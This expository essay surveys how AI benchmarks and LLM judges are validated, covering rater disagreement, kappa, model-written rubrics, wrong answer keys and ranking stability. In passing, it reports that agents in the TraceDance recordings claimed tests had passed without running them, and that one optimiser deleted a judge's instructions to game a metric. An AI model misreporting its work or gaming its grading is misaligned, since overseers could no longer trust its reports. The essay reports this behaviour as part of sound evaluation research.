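Comparing a judge with people gets harder when the people disagree. Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one label, such as the median, and measure how closely the judge matches it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can give the judge an unfair advantage.

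Suppose six people rate a commit message, a developer's short note about a code change, from 0 to 4. Their ratings are 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, so the pooled label, the median, is 2. Two raters differ by 1.7 points on average. A judge that gives a 2 matches the label exactly and so seems far more reliable than the people, although a judge that gave every message a 2 without reading it would do just as well on this message.

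A fairer test holds out one person at a time and compares that person with the median of the others. In the example, people are then off by 1.0 point on average instead of 1.7. The judge still looks better on this one message, so the test has to cover many items.

He and colleagues applied it to three earlier studies, in which people had rated code summaries, commit messages and code readability. In each study, the best judge fell below the human baseline overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 didn't consistently do better than the original judges.

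Some AI judges had appeared to outperform human raters on items where the raters disagreed. For commit messages, a fairer comparison reduced GPT-4's apparent advantage at judging how well a message explained the reason for a change. For code summaries, the researchers had a human rater act as the judge, and this person also seemed to do better than the rest of the panel. Part of the advantage comes from selecting items on which the panel disagrees. This makes the panel look unreliable, but a judge whose ratings weren't used in the selection doesn't face the same disadvantage.

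All six raters gave the same score to only 8.5% of the commit messages when judging how well each one described the change. A single agreement figure for the whole benchmark mixes those messages with others on which the raters hardly agreed.

HealthBench's macro F1 figures avoid pooling by comparing the judge with individual physicians, but a judge can still score higher than physicians just by being more consistent. If each physician gave the usual verdict 85% of the time, independently of the others, two physicians would agree on 74.5% of cases. A judge that always gave the usual verdict would agree with each of them on 85%. It would predict physicians' verdicts well, but it would be wrong whenever the usual verdict is wrong.

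### When failing everything looks like good judgment

Raw agreement can be even more misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built test cases from recorded sessions in which AI agents misbehaved, for instance by claiming that tests had passed without running them. They cut each recording just before the misbehaviour and asked another model for the next step. Three judge models scored the response from 0 to 5 using a rubric, and it passed if its average score was at least 4.

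Two human annotators also judged each of 100 responses. They marked most of the responses as failing, so a program that failed every response would have agreed with the annotators 83.3% of the time. That program's kappa would be zero, compared with 0.40 for the judge panel and 0.31 between the two annotators.

If both annotators failed about 83% of the responses, they would agree on 72% by chance, and a kappa of 0.31 would correspond to about 81% raw agreement. The program that fails everything would therefore agree with the annotators slightly more often than they agree with each other, although it can't tell a good response from a bad one.

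Min and colleagues correctly report that their judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. But the kappa between people is only 0.31, so matching it is a low standard. Both kappas are also quite uncertain, because there were only 100 responses and few of them passed.

### Graders who choose their own criteria

The physicians and annotators in these studies started from the same criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) instead tested what happens when graders write their own criteria. Their benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, has 615 questions from business school cases, such as whether a hospital should promote a brilliant but difficult doctor. A pipeline of language models turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and a judge model applied it.

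As a check, three people who had graded at business schools each wrote their own rubric and graded a model's answer before seeing the automatic version. They often scored the same answer differently. On the ten answers that all three graded, the rank correlation between the automatic and human scores was 0.54.

The annotators then rated 96% of the automatic grades acceptable or mainly acceptable. Accepting a grade is much easier than arriving at it independently, since someone who would have given 70% may find both 60% and 80% reasonable. The 96% is therefore less reassuring than it seems beside the 0.54, and ten answers is a very small sample.

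Patel and colleagues accept that no automatic score can match every human grader when the graders differ, but argue that the scores are good enough for comparing models. Three judge models ranked the three main models in the same order overall, but gave the same order on only 35% of individual questions. Random errors can average out over 615 questions, as with Arena's votes, but a bias that all three judges share would not.

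An answer can score well on a checklist and still have faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 88.4% of the criteria on average, but all of them on only 49.6% of the questions. Even an answer that meets every criterion can contain a false statement that the checklist doesn't mention. HealthBench includes negative criteria for mistakes, but they cover only those that a physician expected.

### When models write, apply and train on the criteria

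Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but models now often write grading criteria too. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests research reports. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the benchmark's research requests and 44,102 criteria using material from Wikipedia, and Gemini 2.5 Pro applied the criteria. Claude Opus 5 came first with 57.0%, six points ahead of Grok 4.5.

Claude Opus 5 may simply write the best reports. The Wikipedia evidence limits what the criteria can include, and the judge's verdicts closely matched human ones, with a macro F1 of 0.893. But that match only shows that the judge applied the criteria correctly, not whether Claude Opus 4.8 chose topics that a later Claude model would also tend to cover. People could write criteria for some of the same requests, which would help to test this.

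TraceDance is even more circular. GPT-5.6 Sol helped write the rubrics, was one of the judges and was among the nine models tested. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed new rubrics and was also both a judge and a tested model. Averaging the scores of three judges from different companies limits the effect of any one model's bias towards itself, but not the effect of preferences that all three share.

Omissions that all the models share are the hardest to detect. If every model leaves out an important point, it won't appear in the criteria, and an answer without it loses no points. The model that audited medical answer keys had the same weakness.

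Expert review of grading criteria helps if the experts are free to change them. GPT-5.5 drafted the Japanese version of HealthBench's criteria, and specialists adopted its proposals for 80.7% of them and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. Later reviewers, who didn't know where each criterion came from, flagged 5.0% of the adopted drafts and 14.1% of the plain translations. The drafts were evidently useful, but reviewers who start from a draft are more likely to catch its errors than to notice a missing criterion.

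Developers can also train models on the criteria used to grade them. *Health-SCORE* (2026) developed health criteria that can serve as training rewards, and also tested them as an aid to an already trained model. With the criteria, GPT-5's HealthBench score for taking the patient's situation into account rose from 0.23 to 0.50, while its accuracy score rose only from 0.64 to 0.69. A second judge model gave almost the same results.

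Much of that gain could be real, since a good doctor does ask about a patient's situation. But a model could also gain some of those points by adding sentences that the judge tends to reward, and a second judge that rewards the same sentences would not reveal this. Optimisation can exploit a flaw in the grading without anyone intending it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic system that was meant to improve a judge's instructions but deleted them instead, because the resulting default rating happened to be closer to the human average.

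One safeguard is to have experts grade some answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. *EvidenceAgentBench*, which tests how well AI agents summarise medical evidence, has set aside 52 answers for this and fixed the analysis in advance. The physicians haven't started grading, and the criteria are still one author's drafts.

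## What studies of many benchmarks show about scores and rankings

When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, every model's score rose but the ranking stayed similar. Some researchers think this is typical of benchmarks. They believe a test with many wrong answers in its key can still show which of two models is better, even if neither score means much by itself.

### When wrong keys leave the ranking alone

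This is true when models almost never match a wrong key. In the score formula from the first section, *q* is then close to zero and the score is (1 − *e*)*a*. On a benchmark where 20% of the keys are wrong, two models that are right on 90% and 80% of the sound items score 72% and 64%. Both scores are far too low, but the better model still leads. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, so evaluators need somewhat more items to be sure of it.

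The order can change if one model matches wrong keys much more often than the other. Here 5% of the keys are wrong:

| Model | *a* | *q* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 85.8% |
| B | 88% | 60% | 86.6% |

In general, the weaker model scores higher when its advantage in *q* is more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times its deficit in *a*. With *e* = 5% that factor is 19, so B needs an advantage of more than 38 points to make up for being two points less accurate. Since *q* can't differ by more than 100 points, B could never make up a deficit of more than 5.3 points. Humanity's Last Exam reported a disagreement rate of 15.4%, and if that share of the keys were wrong, the limit would be about 18 points. Wrong keys therefore mainly affect the ranking of models that are close together, as the leading ones usually are.

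Northcutt and colleagues found that, when models are scored against corrected ImageNet labels, ResNet-18 overtakes the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rises by just 6%. ImageNet currently has too few such images to change the order.

### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), reports that he thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable.

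Statisticians recommend keeping test data locked away, because people who use it repeatedly will end up fitting their models to it. Machine-learning researchers ignored this advice, putting their test sets online and competing on them for years. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks, but wants to explain why the field made a lot of progress with them anyway.

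Hardt's main evidence comes from image recognition. His group built ImageNot, a dataset with as many classes as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. A program chose images from the web by comparing the text around them with the class names, and nobody checked the result. The group then trained the best-known model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. According to the group's summary, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the models ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar relative amount.

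*Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo's essay on what benchmarks are good for, describes an older experiment with a similar result. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their ranking hardly changed.

There is also a mathematical argument that random label errors do little harm. If there are only two possible labels, a model that gives the wrong answer always matches a wrong label. When labels are wrong at random, *q* is therefore 1 − *a*, and the difference between two models' scores is

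*S*₁ − *S*₂ = (1 − 2*e*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂)

The better model stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

*Don't Label Twice* (2024), which Hardt co-wrote, uses this setting to study how to spend a limited labeling budget. Researchers often buy several labels per item and take a majority vote. The paper proves that, for finding the better of two classifiers, it's best to buy one label each for more items.

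For example, 3,000 labels could cover 3,000 items once or 1,000 items three times. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time. The measured gap between the two models is 79% of its true size with three labels per item and 60% with one. But single labels cover three times as many items, which makes the random error in the gap smaller by a factor of √3, or 1.73. Relative to that error, the gap is larger with single labels (0.60 × 1.73 = 1.04, compared with 0.79), so they separate the models more reliably.

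This argument holds only if the errors are unrelated to the models' own mistakes. Many of the errors described in earlier sections, such as the wrong answer about imports and GDP, don't meet that condition. Adding more items won't cancel out a misconception that a model shares with whoever wrote the answer key.

### Why rankings of language models are less stable

Hardt doubts that the stability of the ImageNet era extends to language models. ImageNet models all trained on the same data, but developers of language models use whatever they can find online. A weaker model may therefore rank higher because its training data included more material resembling the test. Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material before testing it. This makes their preparation more equal, but outsiders can't easily do it with models whose weights are private.

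Another difficulty is that when a leaderboard averages ranks across tasks, adding weaker models can change which model leads. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Now add two weaker models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A drops from second to fourth on that task and its average rank becomes 2.00, so B takes the lead with 1.67, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt compares this to the known paradoxes of voting systems, and notes that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change the order at the top.

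Rankings also stop being informative when the leading scores are too close together. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures this with a saturation index. It divides the range of the top models' scores by the uncertainty in their differences, which gives a ratio *R*. The published values fit the formula

saturation = e^(−*R*²)

On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top scores span 1.0 point and the standard error of a difference is 3.4 points. That makes *R* about 0.30 and the index 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top scores span 11.4 points, *R* is 1.23 and the index is 0.22. According to Koyejo, the study found that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models.

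A low index doesn't prove that the ranking is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, where perhaps 15% of the keys are wrong, a 20-point difference in *q* would make a three-point difference in score, which the index would count as a real difference between the models.

### Reworded questions and new kinds of test

In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Paul separates two claims people make from the same score. Consistent results are enough to claim that one model is better than another on a test, but claiming that a model has a capability requires evidence that it also succeeds on questions unlike those in the test. Paul predicts that rewording the questions will preserve the ranking, while changing the structure of the task will make scores fall sharply.

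The first prediction held. Across 264,761 paraphrased questions, rankings within groups of comparable models stayed almost the same (Kendall's tau above 0.9). For the second, Paul compares two benchmarks with their successors:

| Older test | Score | Newer test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.37% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% |

The SWE-bench comparison is out of date. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in Scale AI's revised version of SWE-bench Pro. The higher score is partly due to newer models, but Scale AI also repaired or removed hundreds of tasks, many of which had rejected correct solutions. Faulty tasks therefore probably caused some of the drop that Paul attributes to unfamiliar ones.

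The ARC-AGI scores date from spring 2026, so newer models may do better on those too. They are also hard to compare, because ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles with coloured grids, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. A model that fails at the games may still be good at the puzzles. The drop does show that success at the puzzles was a poor guide to success at the games. Anyone who had read the ARC-AGI-2 score as a measure of general reasoning would have expected a much higher score on ARC-AGI-3.

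Koyejo thinks that defenders and critics of benchmarks are mostly arguing about different uses of the same number. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs to know only which is better, so a benchmark can serve as a compass. A regulator deciding whether to allow a system needs a certificate, meaning a score whose level they can trust. A developer misled by a benchmark wastes a training run, while a bad certificate can harm members of the public who had no say in the test. Koyejo adds that even the ranking has to be checked, because developers who train for a benchmark can change the ranking as well as the scores.

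### What a stable ranking measures

A ranking can be perfectly repeatable and still rank models on something other than the ability in the benchmark's name. Bean and colleagues studied how benchmark makers deal with this problem. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. They used GPT-4o mini to remove those clearly off topic, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

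Most of the papers, 78.2%, defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without either, you can't tell whether a model came first by luck, which is a problem even if you only want rankings.

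These percentages come from human labelling. A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, and average agreement was 0.52 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. A benchmark maker and a reviewer may well disagree about what counts as evidence of validity, so small differences between the percentages don't mean much.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. If these labels are accurate, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. For capability benchmarks, rankings often matched about as well between groups as within them.

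One explanation is that all these tests mostly measure the same general ability. The choice of models may also have made the rankings look more alike, since the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a very large model will beat a very small one on almost any test. Comparing models of similar strength might separate reasoning from knowledge better. The same caution applies to Hardt's evidence, because a ranking that carries over from one test to another may only show that generally better models do well on both.

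Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, in that tests meant to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently, perhaps because their makers had different things in mind. The accuracy score on BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social bias, seems to be mislabeled as a measure of bias, since it ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. Desai and colleagues point out that this score is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

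### Equal scores, different mistakes

Two models with the same score can also differ in ways that matter to users. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Models with similar accuracy gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the questions. Among models with accuracy above 60%, answers still differed on 16% to 38% of the questions.

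Those results come from older models, and models have less room to disagree as their scores rise. Two models that each answer 96% of a test correctly can differ on at most 8% of it. The published range no longer applies to tests on which current models score close to 100%.

The second part of the paper shows why the type of mistake matters. Yang and Wang simulated a study of a drug's side effects, in which the drug's true effect was 1.0 on the study's scale and an AI system labelled the patients' records. A system that made random mistakes and was 85% accurate produced an estimate of 0.62. Two others were about 94% accurate, but one mostly missed side effects in patients who took the drug, and the other mostly missed them in patients who didn't. Their estimates, 0.37 and 1.43, were both further from the true effect than the less accurate system's.

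They then reanalysed two published studies, replacing the original human labels with models' labels. In a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren, human graders' essay scores had given an effect of 0.44. With eight models as graders, the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to the original. In a study of Russian state television, some models' labels confirmed that the coverage tended to credit officials with good economic news, while others' labels suggested that it tended to blame them for bad news.

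The simulation doesn't depend on the human labels, which may be wrong, or on the essay graders, which included small models that were not among the leading ones. A researcher who picks a model by its overall accuracy can't tell from that figure whether its mistakes fall mainly on one of the groups being compared.

### Finding faulty items from patterns of answers

The same differences between models can help to find wrong keys. On a sound question, stronger models should match the key more often than weaker ones. If the pattern runs the other way, something may be wrong with the question. These invented figures show the difference:

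| Models | Match the key on a hard, sound item | Match the key on a miskeyed item |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 25% | 30% |
| Average | 45% | 15% |
| Strong | 90% | 2% |

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, turns this idea into a formula. Every test-taker has an ability θ, and every item has its own curve for how the chance of success changes with ability:

*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*k*(θ − *b*)))

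Here *b* is the item's difficulty and *k* is how sharply it separates weak test-takers from strong ones. Someone with very low ability succeeds with probability *c*, such as 25% when guessing among four options. Someone with very high ability succeeds with probability *d*, which should be close to 1. A program finds the values that best fit everyone's answers. If *d* is close to 0, even the strongest test-takers don't give the recorded answer.

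*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, a Stanford paper, used simpler statistics based on the same idea. For each question, it checked whether models that answered correctly also tended to do well on other questions and on the whole test. For a good question, these correlations should be positive. Experts then reviewed the questions with the most suspicious values. Stanford AI Lab reports that on the benchmark with the highest rate, 84% of the 50 most suspicious questions were flawed, and that the rate was lower on the other eight. One flaw in a Thai exam came from scanning software that had read the numeral for seven as a three.

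Correcting flawed items in GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second, probably because of errors in the grader. When the researchers examined 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 had a problem, and in 93% of those cases the scoring program had rejected correct answers. A grader that rejects "$4.00" penalises only the models that write answers that way, whereas a wrong key is wrong for every model. Each model then has its own *e* in the score formula, so the errors can change the ranking.

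*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* applied the full formula to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models. It fitted each item twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once with *d* fixed at 0, and flagged the 874 items whose answers were better explained by *d* = 0. GPT-5.4 then judged the labels, given other models' arguments for both sides. Excluding items where either answer was acceptable, 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels were wrong. Of all 874 flagged labels, 81% were wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the labels that weren't flagged.

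Simply counting how many of the ten strongest models rejected the key worked nearly as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. With only seven models, the full method's precision in its top 100 fell from 98% to 71%. A bigger concern is that a model, not a person, decided which labels were wrong. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the list, but the judge and the panel could still make the same mistakes.

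Four of the seven benchmarks test whether a model can pick the best of several answers. Developers use them to evaluate reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Many of the wrong labels came from mechanical rules. In one geometry item, both answers correctly give an angle of 37°, but the one in a short paragraph is labeled better than the one with numbered steps.

On these items, *q* also differed widely between real models. Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, which ranks high on one of the leaderboards, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, while other reward models agreed with 38%. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a 40-point difference in *q* changes the score by two points. On one part of RM-Bench, where the audit flagged 32% of the items, it would change the score by about 13 points.

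The developers trained the model on 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets. Those pairs may have included benchmark items or others made by the same rules, but the developers haven't released the data, so nobody outside the company can check. The model may also have learned the same preferences some other way.

### Benchmarks where 100% should be possible

Once models score about 95% on a test with some wrong keys, developers tend to assume that the remaining errors come from flaws in the test and move on to a harder one. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that this hides real failures. As the first section showed, a score at the ceiling doesn't prove that a model is right on every sound item.

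Researchers revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguities, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*, defines these as tests on which a reliable model should score 100%. With the bad questions removed, even one lost point indicates a model error. The best models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems.

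Those models are now almost two years old, so we can infer little about current ones from their failures. The method is still useful, especially for simple tasks that people want to hand over without checking. But a perfect score is more convincing when the test has more questions. By a standard rule of thumb, a model that makes no mistakes on *n* independent questions could still have a true error rate of up to 3/*n*. For 200 questions that is 1.5%, or up to 15,000 mistakes in a million invoices.

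Paul found that two models that both scored 100% on a test differed about forty-fold in how sensitive they were to paraphrasing. A cleaned benchmark with only one version of each question would give both models a perfect score.

### Whether models repeat errors in published texts

Wrong answer keys and models' mistakes can come from the same source. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, whose test of five models came up in the section on MMLU, looked for such sources in training data. In a dataset of European Union law, 95.5% of the 2,082 errors that the author could check were still uncorrected. In the French version of one directive, for example, the uncorrected text requires employers to keep records for at least one year, but the correction says two.

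The five models answered without access to the documents, and 45% of the answers that gave a single version gave the erroneous one. With only 59 questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 31% to 60%. The observed error rate was higher for corrections to the scope of a rule (53%) than for other corrections (32%). Only one of the 295 answers was a form of "I don't know".

Across all 295 answers, the models gave the erroneous version 19% of the time and the corrected version 24% of the time. They would therefore have scored nearly the same on a test written from the uncorrected texts as on one written from the corrected texts, and the scores would not have shown which test had the wrong key.

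When given both versions side by side, the models picked the corrected one 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly chose whichever came second. When each passage also had a date and a label identifying the correction, those four chose correctly in 99 to 100% of cases, so they could use this information but didn't have it otherwise. A model that audits answer keys on subjects like this would need to be given the official corrections.

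The study can't show that the errors in the models' answers came from the datasets it examined. A direct test on a smaller model trained on legal texts found no sign of that link. An AI model also wrote the questions and judged the answers, and people checked only a few examples.

### When models make the same mistakes

Methods that use agreement between models to find wrong keys work best if the models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

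*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% both accept a false claim 0.5% of the time if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation is 0.25, about what was measured in models' written verdicts, both accept it 2.1% of the time, about four times as often.

One study tested 15 open models on true and false statements from five datasets. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly reduced the number of errors they shared. On one measure, both models accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same one. On another measure, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

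Larger panels have the same problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which nine leading judge models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. They also cite earlier work showing that models' errors become more correlated as they improve.

Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and, when asked separately, that it is more than 72, both must have made a mistake. But a model that rejects the true statement and accepts the false one is consistent, so this check misses the confident errors that would do the most damage in an audit.

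Agreement between models is weaker evidence that they are right when they judge true-or-false claims, because all the models that are wrong must give the same answer. A four-option multiple-choice question has three wrong answers and a numerical problem has countless, so models are less likely to make the same mistake by accident. This helps explain why the twelve models were nearly always right when they unanimously rejected MMLU answer keys. Having more possible wrong answers helps less when the models have all read the same mistaken source, as with the uncorrected regulations.
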